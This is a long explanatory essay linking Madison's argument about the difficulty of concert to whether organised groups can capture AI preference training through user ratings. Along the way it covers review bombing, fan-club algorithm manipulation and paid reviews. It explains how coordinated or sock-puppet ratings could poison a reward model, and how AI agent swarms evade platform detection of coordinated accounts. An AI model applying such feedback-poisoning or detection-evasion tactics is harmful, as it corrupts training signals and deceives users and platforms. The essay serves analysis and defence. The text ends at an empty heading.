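# Online coordination and Madison's argument from the difficulty of concert: can organised groups capture user feedback to AI systems?

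## What did Madison argue, and why does it matter for AI trained on user ratings?

James Madison, a leading framer of the United States Constitution and later the country's fourth president, argued in 1787 that a large republic protects its citizens from an oppressive majority better than a small one does. Part of his argument was that people who share an oppressive aim but are scattered over a large country have trouble finding out how many they are, and acting together once they know. This premise can be called the difficulty of concert, because "concert" was the eighteenth-century word for acting together by agreement.

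The premise matters again because of how companies train AI chatbots. Users can rate the answers they get, with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a choice between two replies, and companies use some of this feedback to adjust later versions of the model. An organised minority might therefore capture the system, making it behave as the minority wishes and against what users as a whole would choose. The obvious reason to think the system is safe is the number of users, much as Madison relied on the number and variety of people in the Union. How well numbers protect the system depends on why size helped in Madison's argument, and he gave two reasons, one of which can fail while the other holds.

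### The argument of Federalist No. 10

Madison published the argument in the New York *Daily Advertiser* of 22 November 1787 as *The Federalist 10*, now usually called *Federalist No. 10*. It was one of the newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote to win support for the proposed Constitution. Madison set out to show that a large territory suited free government better, contrary to the widespread view at the time that free government could survive only in a small one.

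In *Federalist No. 10*, Madison defined a faction as a number of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest "adverse to the rights of other citizens" or to the lasting interests of the whole community. A group that is organised, large or angry is therefore a faction only if its aim is adverse in one of these ways.

The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to that part of the definition, saying he knew of no group that had ever admitted to being hostile to the community's permanent interests. Weiner (2017), in *After Federalist No. 10*, answers that a criminal need not confess to be guilty, and that opposition to the public good is likewise a matter of fact, whatever the group says about itself. This seems right as a reading of Madison, but anyone who has to apply the definition still faces Dahl's difficulty. A company looking at a burst of hostile ratings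 can perhaps see that people organised it, but that does not show whether they are a faction or customers with a fair complaint.

Madison argued that a constitution can only control the effects of faction. Removing its causes would mean abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions and interests. He thought abolishing liberty would be worse than faction itself, and that people would not all have the same opinions and interests as long as they reasoned fallibly and owned different kinds and amounts of property.

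Madison covered minority factions in two sentences. He argued that a minority may obstruct the government and disturb the peace, but it cannot turn its aims into law because the majority votes it down.

When the faction is a majority, the same voting rule works in its favour, and Madison did not expect conscience to hold it back. *Vices of the Political System of the United States*, his memorandum of April 1787, had already gone through the motives that might restrain a majority. Prudence ought to be enough, since oppression eventually harms the oppressors too, but people ignore it. Concern for reputation weakens as more people share the blame. Religion does little, because even under oath, members of assemblies vote for things they would refuse to do alone. Madison added that if two people out of three have an interest opposed to the rights of the third, nobody would call the third safe,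 and that there is no reason to expect better of two thousand people facing one thousand.

The remaining remedies were to prevent a majority from having the same oppressive passion or interest at the same time, or to make such a majority unable "to concert and carry into effect schemes of oppression". Madison argued that a direct democracy, in which a small number of citizens assemble and govern in person, offers neither. It has few distinct interests, so one of them will often command a majority, and the assembly puts everybody in one place to talk. A republic instead elects representatives and can govern more people over a larger area. Madison hoped that representatives would refine public opinion, but he relied mainly on the republic's size.

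### Two checks and three obstacles

Madison argued that a larger society contains more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share an oppressive motive. If a majority does share one, its members will find it harder to act on it together, which is the difficulty of concert.

These are separate protections. Let *m* be the probability that a majority comes to share an oppressive motive, and *c* the probability that such a majority manages to act. The danger is then *m* × *c*. Madison thought that enlarging a republic lowers both, but *m* depends mostly on how many interests a society contains, and *c* on how easily its members can reach each other. If both are one in ten, the danger is one in a hundred. If communication then improves until *c* is nearly 1, the danger rises to nearly one in ten, even though the society is as diverse as before. A majority can also share a motive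 and fail to act. Debtors might form a majority in every state and all want the law to cancel their debts, yet do nothing because none of them knows about the rest.

The two checks are not fully separate, because people who talk to each other more easily may also come to want the same things, in which case better communication raises *m* too. Madison still distinguished them each time he stated the argument. In the April memorandum he wrote that in a large society a common passion is "less apt to be felt", and added that the necessary combinations are harder to form. He made both points again in a letter to Thomas Jefferson of 24 October 1787, a month before the newspaper essay.

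*Federalist No. 10* breaks the second check down further than either text does. Madison wrote that people with a common oppressive motive will find it harder "to discover their own strength" and "to act in unison with each other". He added a third impediment, that where people know their purpose is unjust or dishonourable, communication "is always checked by distrust in proportion to the number" who have to agree.

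Discovering a group's strength is a problem of information. A farmer in Georgia who wants the government to print money and wipe out his debts may have allies in every state, but he has little reason to take a risk if he cannot count them. A reliable tally would remove this obstacle even if nobody had yet made a plan.

Acting in unison is a problem of logistics. The farmer and his allies may know how many they are, but they still have to agree on one measure, one set of candidates and one moment to act, and then tell everyone in time. Weiner adds that delay is part of the difficulty, a point Madison left unstated. Madison's correspondence, which fills more than thirty published volumes, proves that people in his day could communicate political plans over long distances. But they could not do it fast, and Madison believed that passions cool while letters travel.

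Distrust becomes a greater obstacle as a shameful plan needs more people, because the recruiter has to reveal the plan to each of them and any one may give it away. If every person approached has a one-in-a-hundred chance of betraying the plan, a conspiracy of ten stays secret about nine times in ten, one of a hundred a little more than a third of the time, and one of five hundred less than once in a hundred. The obstacle is therefore overwhelming for a scheme that needs a majority of a nation, but slight for one that needs a dozen friends. This calculation simplifies what Madison had in mind, but it gives the sense of his phrase "in proportion to the number".

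Distrust is also the only one of these obstacles that hinders bad purposes more than good ones. Not knowing their own strength and being unable to coordinate hinder honest reformers as much as oppressors, but distrust hinders only people who know they are doing wrong, or at least doing something others would condemn. A group convinced that it is right can recruit openly. Madison defined faction by its effect on the rights of others, and people are good at thinking well of their own motives, so a faction in his sense can have members who feel no shame and whom distrust does not hinder.

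Hamilton, who would soon be Madison's co-author, doubted the whole scheme. According to *Madison v. Hamilton* (Sheehan, 2004), he argued at the Constitutional Convention in June 1787 that groups with a shared interest could combine more easily than Madison supposed. He added that the representatives of even a large country would still meet in one room, where a demagogue could sway them as in any small assembly. He also noted that a small portion of a large district frequently carries an election. This last point is more relevant to chatbot ratings than anything in Madison's reply to the problem of minorities.

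### What the essays of 1791 added

By late 1791 Madison and Hamilton were opponents. Hamilton was running the Treasury, and Madison had begun a series of articles in a new Philadelphia newspaper, the *National Gazette*, opposing the administration's policies. In two of the December articles, he returned to the question of a country's size, this time considering the disadvantages of a large one.

Madison's *Consolidation*, dated 5 December 1791, argued against merging the states into a single government, partly because the people would lose control of the legislature. Without state governments to serve as local organs, he wrote, neither "the voice nor the sense of ten or twenty millions of people" could ever combine or take effect. People would first find it impossible to act together, then their scattered protests would achieve nothing, and in time "a universal silence and insensibility"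 would leave the government free to do as it liked. In 1787 Madison had argued that the difficulty of acting together protected minorities from an unjust majority; here he argued that it also protects bad rulers from the people. *Government*, published in the *National Gazette* on 2 January 1792, applies the same idea to kings, arguing that the larger a bad prince's dominions are, the less he has to fear from "combinations against him".

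*Public Opinion*, published in the *National Gazette* on 19 December, contains Madison's remark most relevant to later technology. He wrote that anything that helps people exchange their views is "equivalent to a contraction of territorial limits", and his examples were good roads, domestic commerce, a free press, the circulation of newspapers and the coming and going of representatives. Size in this sense means how hard it is for people to reach each other, so a country can shrink without losing territory. Madison therefore knew that the difficulty of concert depended on communications, which he had seen change and expected to change further. According to Weiner, he noted in a memorandum of 1834 that steamboats and railroads had made communication across the whole Union quicker than it had once been between the remote parts of Virginia, and the prospect did not alarm him.

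In *Public Opinion*, Madison said that better communication favours liberty in a country whose territory is too extensive. He did not discuss what it would do for factions, though perhaps he should have. By the reasoning of *Federalist No. 10*, newspapers that help citizens unite against a corrupt ministry will also help debtors unite against creditors. Distrust offers one way to reconcile the two positions. If shameful schemes need secrecy and honourable ones do not, then open channels such as newspapers help honest majorities more than dishonest ones. Madison does not make this argument, and it holds only if factions are ashamed of their aims. It also leaves open whether any of the obstacles he described remain now that communication is so easy.

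*Public Opinion* also contains a warning that has no counterpart in the essay of 1787. The larger a country is, Madison wrote, the harder it is to ascertain its real opinion, and the easier it is to counterfeit. He went on to say that once individuals know or presume what the opinion of a large country is, they find it the more respectable for the country's size. Put together, these make a forger's paradise: where the public is large, a false version of its opinion is both easier to pass off and worth more. (Sheehan gives the point the other way round, writing that extensive territory makes it difficult for a faction to counterfeit public opinion. Madison's sentence does not support that.)

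He acted on the worry two years later. Sheehan describes how Madison and James Monroe drafted a model resolution for local meetings to adopt during the war between Britain and France. They wanted to show the "genuine sense" of the farming population, in contrast to what they took to be a counterfeit coming from the commercial towns. The organisers regarded this coordinated campaign, with its template text, as a way to correct false opinion, but their opponents might well have said it produced false opinion.

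Historians disagree about how far Madison had changed his mind by 1791. On the older account, he spent the 1780s trying to shield national politics from popular majorities, then came to value them once he was in opposition. Sheehan attributes versions of this account to Stanley Elkins and Eric McKitrick and to Jack Rakove, and rejects it. She thinks Madison always wanted a republic of "practicable" extent, large enough to frustrate unjust majorities and small enough for a just one to form and be heard. Banning, in *James Madison: Federalist*, also denies that Madison reversed himself. He thinks most biographers took that mistaken idea from Hamilton, and he blames the habit of treating *Federalist No. 10* as the key to all of Madison's beliefs. Gibson (2005), in *Veneration and Vigilance*, takes an intermediate position: Madison gradually came to defend public opinion as a way for citizens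 to watch and influence their representatives, in a republic whose size made that difficult. Sheehan (2005), in *Public Opinion and the Formation of Civic Character in Madison's Republican Theory*, replied that Gibson overstated the change.

Madison's letter to Jefferson shows that he understood in 1787 that the difficulty of concert hinders resistance to those in power as well as oppression. He warned that his doctrine held only "within a sphere of a mean extent". Oppressive combinations form too easily in a society that is too small, and "a defensive concert" against those in power becomes too difficult in one that is too large. He left this warning out of *Federalist No. 10*, which was meant to persuade New Yorkers that a big Union was safe, and brought it back when he thought the government had become the danger.

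### Ratings as votes

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful or polite. Preference training then adjusts the model to produce more answers like those people rated well and fewer like those they rated badly.

In the most familiar version, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Engineers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those picks. Given a question and an answer, it outputs a single number, *r*. A common formula turns the numbers for two answers, A and B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

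P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If both answers have the same number, the formula gives 50 per cent; if A is one point ahead, it gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the numbers until the predicted picks match the real ones as closely as possible. The chatbot's own model then writes answers, and the reward model scores them. Each score serves as the reward signal, the number used in training as a measure of how good an answer was. An algorithm changes the chatbot's model a little at a time to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Other methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the comparisons.

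People can rate only a tiny fraction of the answers a chatbot might give, so the reward model has to generalise from those ratings. Unlike a vote on a bill, which settles one measure, a batch of ratings that favour flattery, for example, can raise the scores of flattering answers to questions no rater saw. Generalisation also gives people a motive for poisoned feedback, meaning ratings intended to change what a model learns rather than to report how good an answer was.

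The reason to expect little harm from poisoned feedback is that other users' ratings dilute it. Suppose a million users compare two styles of answer and 60 per cent prefer the first. If another thousand people coordinate to back the second, the first style's share falls to 59.94 per cent, a change nobody would notice. Madison argued similarly that a minority faction can make noise but the majority will outvote it.

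However, outvoting works only if enough other users rate the answers. If only 500 ordinary users ever rate a question, and they split 60 to 40 as before, the same thousand people bring the first style's share down to 20 per cent. They are a minute fraction of all users but two thirds of those who rate this question, which makes them Hamilton's small portion of a large district. Outvoting then no longer protects anybody, and the only remaining protection is the difficulty of concert. The thousand still have to find each other, agree on what to do and trust each other to do it. But the obstacle Madison tied most closely to numbers is much smaller for a thousand people than for half a nation.

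The users on the losing side are badly placed to respond. Weiner points out that Madison's two sentences on minorities assume an open contest, in which the majority sees what the minority is after and votes against it. Drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, he argues that this assumption fails when a government hands out small favours, because each taxpayer's share of the cost is too small to be worth fighting. Ordinary chatbot users have even less reason to resist, since most would not know a contest was going on. They are unlikely to form a "defensive concert", clicking thumbs-up on good answers to offset a campaign they have never heard of.

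Madison's distinctions also help to separate three things that look alike in a table of ratings. The first is a bias that millions of users share without communicating. If most people enjoy flattery, ratings will favour it, which is a common motive without concert. The second is open organisation, as when Madison and Monroe circulated their model resolution. The third is one person running many sock puppets, accounts that pose as independent people. This is the counterfeit opinion Madison wrote about in 1791, and the difficulty of concert gives no protection against it, because a person acting alone doesn't need to find allies or trust them.

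## Does cheap communication remove the obstacles Madison relied on?

The political theorist Danielle Allen makes the most direct case that easy communication removes the obstacles Madison relied on, in *How social media has undermined our constitutional architecture*, a Washington Post column from August 2022. She complains that teachers of *Federalist No. 10* explain how representatives filter public opinion but forget that Madison also relied on distance. Rivers and mountains kept people with extreme views from finding each other, so they had to work through their representatives. Allen argues that Facebook removed this obstacle by binding factions together across the whole country.

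The column's claim is not based on a study of how any particular group organised. But cheap communication has not equally affected the three obstacles Madison named.

### Discovery, unison and distrust

Groups can now discover their own strength much more easily, especially when their opinions are rare. If one person in ten thousand holds a certain view, a town of five thousand probably has nobody who does. A platform with a hundred million users has about ten thousand of them, and they can find each other by searching for the same words. Hashtags, the labels users add to their posts, gather what strangers have written on a subject. A forum keeps them in contact and usually shows how many members it has.

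Haidt and Rose-Stockwell (2019), in *The Dark Psychology of Social Networks*, trace public counts to 2009, when Facebook added its Like button and for the first time gave posts a visible measure of popularity. A hesitant supporter can see from such a count how many others agree, and knows that they can see it too. The debtor in Georgia had no such count. But a like takes almost no effort and commits nobody to do anything, so the count overstates how many people would act. Chatbots generally don't show users how others have rated an answer, so a group that wants to influence one has to find its members elsewhere and can't watch its ratings add up.

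Acting in unison is easier too, since one post can carry the instructions, the deadline and a link to the target. Twitter users had to copy and paste a message to pass it on until 2009, when the Retweet button reduced this to a click. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) recounts how activists in 2018 gathered allies on Reddit to upvote posts about Donald Trump until Google associated his picture with the word "idiot". Their instruction fitted into a sentence, but a more complicated plan can still go wrong when everyone has received it, because some members will misunderstand it or carry it out badly.

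The effect on distrust is harder to judge. In Madison's day a conspirator who talked could name the others, but a member of an anonymous forum can reveal only the plan and some pseudonyms, so joining a dishonourable scheme carries less personal risk. It may also cause less shame. Haidt and Rose-Stockwell cite the psychologist Molly Crockett, who argues that empathy and time to cool off are less likely to stop people joining a mob when they cannot see the victim's face and can take sides by pressing a button.

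But anonymity also makes fellow members harder to trust. Nobody can tell whether a new recruit is a sympathiser, a journalist or an employee of the target, or whether the people who promised to help did anything. With a thousand members, a leak is practically certain. A leak can ruin a scheme that takes months, but a campaign that lasts one evening may be over before the target hears of it. So a quick plan with no names attached has less need of secrecy, even though anonymity doesn't make secrets safer.

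### More factions, or stronger ones?

Most other writers who invoke Madison against the internet worry less about how people organise than about what they come to want. In *America Is Living James Madison's Nightmare*, Jeffrey Rosen (2018) reads Madison as saying that factions arise when opinion forms and spreads quickly, and can dissolve when the public has time to consider its long-term interests. Rosen thinks social media have taken away that time and let scattered citizens gather in virtual factions that hear only their own views. He is right about speed, but technology is only part of the explanation. The National Constitution Center's *'The Ultimate Justice of the People'* also blames a political system that has become more democratic, so that decisions are no longer insulated from the public, and more centralised, which has raised the stakes of national politics.

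To explain how outrage spreads, Haidt and Rose-Stockwell cite a study by William Brady and others of half a million tweets, in which each moral or emotional word increased a tweet's spread by 20 per cent on average. This is good evidence that anger spreads online. But people can pass on each other's anger without carrying out any plan, so the study mainly supports a rise in *m*, the probability that a majority shares an oppressive motive. Haidt and Rose-Stockwell's history of the Like and Retweet buttons, which they also use to explain outrage, is more relevant to *c*, the probability that people with such a motive manage to act together.

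The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related argument in his 2001 book *Republic.com*. In *Whose Republic?*, a review of the book, Chander describes its central idea as the paradox that the internet might undermine the republic by making communities easier to form. Sunstein (2017), in *#Republic*, applied the idea to social media, which he thinks sort people into like-minded groups and amplify the views they already hold.

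A reviewer for the Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central banking system, was not convinced, and cited a study by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro which found that online readers only slightly prefer news outlets that match their politics. The reviewer also noted that Sunstein concedes most people do not consume news in a partisan way. Political polarisation in America, the reviewer added, has grown fastest since 1996 among older people, who use the internet less than the young. These findings count against the idea that the internet has sorted the whole public into hostile camps, but they have little bearing on a few thousand committed people in one forum, who may be enough for a campaign of ratings.

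Shortly after the 2016 election, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published *Reading James Madison in Light of Twitter and Donald Trump*, a defence of Madison which argues that factional interests online "proliferate rather than consolidate". If so, the internet would extend the sphere, in Madison's phrase, by adding to the variety of parties and interests, making a majority with a single oppressive motive less likely. In this account, even the Republicans who had just won were too divided to be the unified majority Madison feared.

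That is a reasonable defence of Madison's first check, but it concerns majorities. Where few ordinary users rate an answer, a minority of the public can outvote them. If the internet has replaced a handful of large factions with thousands of small ones, a system that learns from ratings faces more groups that might try to capture it.

### Why people who agree may still do nothing

All these writers tend to assume that people who share a motive and can communicate will act on it, but Mancur Olson, the economist on whom Weiner draws, thought they usually would not. As Xiao and colleagues summarise his theory, a group's members share the benefit of success whether or not they helped, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Olson thought the problem was worse in large groups, which are harder to organise and give each member less reason to contribute. Even members who knew their numbers,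 agreed on a plan and trusted each other completely could still choose not to take part.

A little algebra shows what cheap communication changes. For someone who cares only about the result and any private reward, helping is worthwhile if

*p* × *v* + *s* > *k*

where *p* is how much one person's help raises the chance of success, *v* is what success is worth to that person, *s* is any private reward for helping, and *k* is the cost. Suppose that each person's help raises the chance by one in a thousand and that there is no private reward. For a keen member, to whom success is worth 50 dollars, helping is worth five cents. Three hours of work at 20 dollars an hour would cost 60 dollars, so even this member stays out. But a click that takes three seconds costs less than two cents, and now the keen member joins in. Somebody to whom success is worth five dollars would gain half a cent, and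 still does not bother.

One-click tasks therefore weaken Olson's obstacle most for people who care intensely, but do not remove it. If the campaign were so large that each click mattered a hundredth as much, the keen member's gain would fall to a twentieth of a cent, too little to justify even a click. In practice, many people enjoy taking part or want to be seen doing so, which adds to *s*.

Olson's theory also reverses Madison's ranking of dangers, since a small group with a lot at stake will often organise, even without social media, while the large public it harms does not. Sunstein raised this difficulty for Madison in The New York Review of Books in 2009. He wrote that factions such as oil companies still exert their will in a large republic, so a law nominally meant to reduce air pollution may partly serve private interests.

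Clicking is only part of the work. Xiao and colleagues cite a model that divides online collective action into five stages: identifying a problem and finding others who care about it, debating what to do, preparing, acting, and assessing the result. A one-click task makes the fourth stage almost effortless, but somebody still has to do the rest. Xiao and colleagues blame skipped stages for many failures, and note that over 99 per cent of the petitions for better privacy protection on Change.org never reach "victory" status. Easy action thus shifts Olson's problem from the many who click to the few who organise, who may not be willing to do hours of unpaid work for a benefit that everybody shares.

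### How fan clubs get the work done

Some fans of pop stars try to raise a star's figures on social media, because brands and television producers look at those figures when they choose whom to hire. The fans like, comment on and replay videos in ways they believe the platforms' algorithms reward.

From 2021 to 2023 Xiao and colleagues studied 43 "core fans", who help run 12 fan clubs in China with from 100,000 to more than a million followers each. Each core fan had organised over 30 campaigns for particular events on top of the daily routine. Two researchers joined the organisers' private discussions and spent an hour or two each weekday doing the same repetitive liking, reposting and commenting as ordinary members. The team also interviewed 15 ordinary members. One described Olson's problem almost exactly, saying that the work was exhausting, that one user's small effort might make no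 difference, and that other fans would do it anyway.

Organisers first answer such doubts with arguments. They tell members about other stars who won contracts after their fans improved their numbers, and suggest that brands are watching. When arguments are not enough, they turn to what fans call guilt-tripping. One organiser explained that the story should start with the star's past struggles, which the fans' apathy would waste, then describe the star's present isolation, and then make the future as alarming as possible. Some clubs also offer a private reward: they consider how much of this work each member has done when handing out perks such as priority access to concert tickets. This raises *s* in the inequality, and members who left the work to others miss out.

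The organisers also work out what members should do. They don't know how the algorithms work, so they experiment and borrow from tutorials that other clubs publish. One learned from a fan employed at Weibo's parent company that a topic was more likely to trend if people concentrated on its top post. She wrote this into a new tutorial, and her club's next topic trended for about two hours. Organisers keep tutorials simple and usually make them as images, which members find easier to follow than text or video. One organiser asks for plays on the video site Bilibili in the morning, because fans are at work then and can leave a video looping in a browser. In the evening they are more likely to use the phone app, which needs a click every 20 minutes.

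Harder tasks require a division of labour. On Weibo, fans believe that long chains of replies make a comment more visible, but only if the people replying have paid membership and a "die-hard fan" badge, which they earn by interacting with an account on at least five days in thirty. Replies from other fans can look like the work of bots, and the platform may push the comments to the bottom. Chinese fans of Korean stars form smaller and closer groups, so their organisers let only qualified members use the tactic. The followings of Chinese stars are too large to control, so their organisers often tell everyone to avoid the tactic. Size still makes some kinds of concert harder, even with instant communication.

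The organisers estimate that about 10 per cent of a club's followers take part in simple daily tasks, 3 to 5 per cent in complicated ones, and up to 20 per cent when the star has a new album or a major award nomination. In a club with 500,000 followers, that is about 50,000 people for daily tasks and 15,000 to 25,000 for a complicated campaign. These are guesses, and they may be too high because the organisers have reason to be proud of their clubs. If they are even roughly right, most members leave the work to others, as Olson predicted, but those who take part still make up a very large group.

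The effect of this effort on the rankings is less certain. Organisers often judge success by eye, the plans sometimes included the researchers' own suggestions, and one of the researchers is herself a core fan. The platforms' reactions are better evidence. Weibo moved entertainment topics to a separate trending list in December 2020 after fans repeatedly manipulated the main one. Melon, South Korea's leading music streaming service, changed its rankings in 2023 to exclude songs that fans played on mute.

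Distrust seems to hinder these clubs very little. They publish their tutorials, and organisers hide their real names from the hundreds of thousands of people they instruct. Fans think they are helping someone they love, so they have little reason for secrecy. But they sometimes go beyond organising openly. Fans registered several accounts each to raise the number of people apparently waiting for an actor's new drama, in effect running sock puppets on a small scale.

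A group trying to steer a chatbot would lack some of these advantages. Fans can see within hours whether a topic is trending and adjust their tutorial. People who rate a chatbot's answers may wait months for a new version of the model, and even then they cannot tell whether their ratings affected it. Organisers would find it harder to keep members working without visible results.

### Can opponents organise too?

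A group's opponents can use the same tools to organise. Rival fan clubs copy each other's tutorials, and players sometimes respond to large numbers of hostile game reviews by posting many friendly ones. Organised groups may therefore cancel each other out, much as Madison hoped competing interests would.

Opponents can organise in response only if they notice the campaign and care enough to act, which ordinary chatbot users are unlikely to do. Even a successful response does not restore the original result. In the earlier example, a thousand organised users outweighed 500 ordinary ones and cut the preferred style's share from 60 to 20 per cent. If a thousand opponents organise in response, the share recovers to 52 per cent. The preferred style wins again, but narrowly, and four fifths of the ratings now come from the two campaigns. A model trained on those ratings would learn ordinary users'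 preference only weakly.

### One operator with thousands of accounts

Madison's three obstacles do not hinder a single operator who controls many accounts. Olson's obstacle does not either, because the operator has nobody else to leave the work to.

Labour used to limit such operators. In 2016 employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts by hand. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Software has since taken over part of the work. In July 2024 the Justice Department (2024) announced a search of 968 social media accounts that Russian actors had used for what it called an AI-enhanced bot farm.

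Schroeder and colleagues expect AI agents, programs that use language models to plan and carry out tasks, to remove much of the remaining labour. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. One adversary could run thousands of AI personas. Platforms usually detect coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent, but a swarm can evade detection by giving each account its own style and schedule.

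*IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of AI-run campaigns, treats swarms and "cyborg propaganda" as distinct ways of running an influence campaign. In cyborg propaganda, real people post material that AI has written for a central organiser. This takes more concert than a swarm, because the organiser still has to recruit those people and keep them interested.

Such swarms already exist, although the known ones are fairly crude. In September 2026 The Jerusalem Post summarised a New York Times investigation that traced campaigns run by AI agents to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. One of the firms, IntelEye, bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to agents built on a Chinese open-source model. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and a co-founder said the agents' comments had not been very successful. He also said the project was defensive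 research and the company does not run influence campaigns. Even so, the firm had that many working accounts without having to persuade anyone to join.

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) points out that it is still unclear whether such campaigns change anyone's mind. That is less reassuring about ratings than about propaganda, because a fake rating can count without persuading a reader, as long as it passes whatever checks the company applies.

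Swarms may also make it harder for real people to organise. Schroeder and colleagues expect users to trust each other less as they realise how much of what they read online may come from machines. Someone who sees ten thousand likes can then no longer assume they come from ten thousand allies, and a friendly recruiter in a forum may be an AI agent.

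## What happens when organised groups flood a rating system?

Review sites have dealt with organised groups for much longer than AI companies have, and they publish their ratings, so outsiders can count them. Their best-known problem is review bombing, a sudden flood of ratings, usually negative, that many people post to move a score or register a protest. Some of these people admit that they chose their rating for such a reason and not to judge the game's quality. *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024) quotes one user of the review site Metacritic who was "just here to help that score get lower", and another who scored a game low in the hope that its publisher, Blizzard, would "wake up" about copy protection.

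### The Last of Us Part II

Sony released the horror game *The Last of Us Part II* on 19 June 2020. Some players resented its two female protagonists, one of them a bodybuilder, and its same-sex romance, which they saw as political propaganda. Trailers had revealed some of this, so opponents had time to prepare. Within days the game had more user reviews than anything else on Metacritic, where anyone with an account can rate a game from 0 to 10. Its average user score was below 5 at first and settled near 5.7 after 40 days, compared with about 7 for a typical game.

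Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo, in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, collected 65,466 written reviews of the game and analysed the 51,120 in English. They searched for signs of fakery, such as usernames made only of digits, near-identical texts, or words repeated to reach the minimum length, and found only 1,722 suspicious reviews, or 3.4 per cent. About 79 per cent of the English reviews came from accounts that had never reviewed anything before, but these accounts gave slightly higher scores than the experienced ones, 5.15 on average against 4.63. If the bombers had created accounts in bulk to drag the score down, the new accounts should have given lower scores than the experienced ones.

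The count of 1,722 is only a rough guide. It may leave out some fakes, because a carefully written one would pass all these tests and Metacritic may have deleted others before the researchers collected their data. It may also include genuine reviews, since a furious player may well type "horrible horrible horrible".

Very negative reviews dominated the first four to six days, and very positive ones arrived more steadily over the following weeks. Some people who gave a 10 wrote that the game did not deserve it, but that they wanted to offset the unfair scores. Cantone and colleagues call them anti-bombers and found that they behaved much like the people they opposed. Few people on either side had reviewed anything before, and both sides wrote short reviews with a narrow range of words. People who gave middling scores wrote more and had more experience.

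The two camps also nearly cancelled each other out. Among the English reviews, 18,892 gave the game 0 or 1 and 17,118 gave it 10, so seven reviews in ten were at the extremes. The English reviews averaged 5.0 overall, and the 15,110 that didn't give extreme scores averaged 5.4.

But that 5.4 is not a clean measure of what ordinary players thought. A cautious review bomber can give a 2, and many honest reviewers give a 0 or a 10, since online ratings tend to cluster at the ends of the scale even without a campaign. PlayStation.Blog's *Players' Choice* (2020) reported that readers of Sony's blog voted the game the best new release of June in "a decisive victory". Those voters were also self-selected, and people who read a console maker's blog presumably like its games.

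To find out what motivated the reviewers, Cantone and colleagues searched the texts for keywords. Reviews with political words made up 14 per cent of the total and had an average score of 3.05. Reviews with "meta-opinions", the researchers' term for views about other people's views, made up 39 per cent. Examples include complaints that critics were dishonest or that the bombers were bigots. These reviews averaged 5.93 and gave more 10s than 0s and 1s combined. The researchers conclude that people in the second wave wrote mainly to answer other reviewers. That is plausible, but 39 per cent is probably too high, because the keywords include "critic", "user" and the stem "scor", which would also match praise for the game's musical score.

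### Who organised whom?

Cantone and colleagues define a review bomb as coordinated, but their data can't show that this one was. They rely on press reports for the claim that a group planned it in advance, and name the anonymous forum 4chan only as a likely place for the planning. Each review has a date but no hour, so they could not look for bursts within a day. They also can't tell from a review whether the reviewer had followed a link from a forum, read about the row in the news, or played the game and hated it, so a planned campaign and many separate reactions to the same headline can produce the same data.

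The same uncertainty applies to the anti-bombers. Cantone and colleagues call their response "grassroots", which seems right because many wrote that they were reacting to the low scores. But people can react to a visible score without organising. In Madison's terms, the reviews show that each side had a common motive, but not that either acted in concert.

The researchers have some evidence that the campaign was not just the work of a handful of trolls. The share of negative reviewers with earlier reviews on Metacritic rose over time, which suggests that the campaign found support among the site's established users, although it may also just mean that experienced reviewers took longer to finish the game. Much of the voting is not visible. Press Start's *Metacritic User REviews* (2020) reported 127,427 ratings for the game by 18 July, about twice the number of written reviews. The rest were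 presumably scores without text, which Metacritic publishes only as part of the total.

Ribeiro (2026), in *Defusing the Bomb*, studied 89 review-bombing incidents marked by moderators on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. The incidents contained 11.8 million reviews, and most of the participants were highly engaged users. Part of the difference from Metacritic must come from Steam's rule that only people who have played a game through its software can review it. Many of the reviews presented geopolitical, cultural or ideological grievances as consumer complaints, demanding refunds and alleging fraud. Ribeiro also found campaigns on both sides of the same issue, some spreading hate speech and others protesting against it. Dahl's objection to Madison therefore has a practical counterpart, since a group with an outside grievance can always claim to be unhappy customers.

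### Paid reviews

Review bombers are already motivated to post, but sellers who want good ratings often have to buy them. Many Amazon sellers did so through private Facebook groups, where they offered to compensate customers for buying and praising a product. For *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into these groups to record which products sellers were seeking reviews for. They identified about 1,500 products over nine months.

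Each of these reviewers is a separate person whom the seller has to find and persuade, not a sock puppet. Payment solves Olson's problem by adding a private reward, but the seller still needs accomplices and so still faces Madison's obstacle of distrust. The research assistants infiltrated the groups easily, yet the trade continued, so the consequences of exposure were evidently too small to stop the sellers.

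After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. Ratings began to fall back after about two weeks. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20, but many sellers cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so the increase alone does not prove that the reviews worked.

Amazon's purge of reviews in mid-March 2020 helped to separate these effects. Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, so sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the purge got little for their money. He et al. used these sellers' products as a comparison group and estimated that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16 per cent. This is good causal evidence if these sellers resembled the others, which the researchers checked.

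The benefit did not last once sellers stopped recruiting paid reviewers. Eight weeks later, the average rating had fallen from 4.4 stars to 4.1, the share of one-star reviews had grown and sales had dropped. He et al. infer that most of these products were poor and that their sellers were deceiving customers. Real buyers eventually corrected the rating, but only after they had paid for the product and been disappointed.

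Sock-puppet operations are harder to study because there is no group for a researcher to join. Outsiders have to infer them from patterns in names, texts and timing, as Cantone and colleagues tried to do.

### Raids from one community on another

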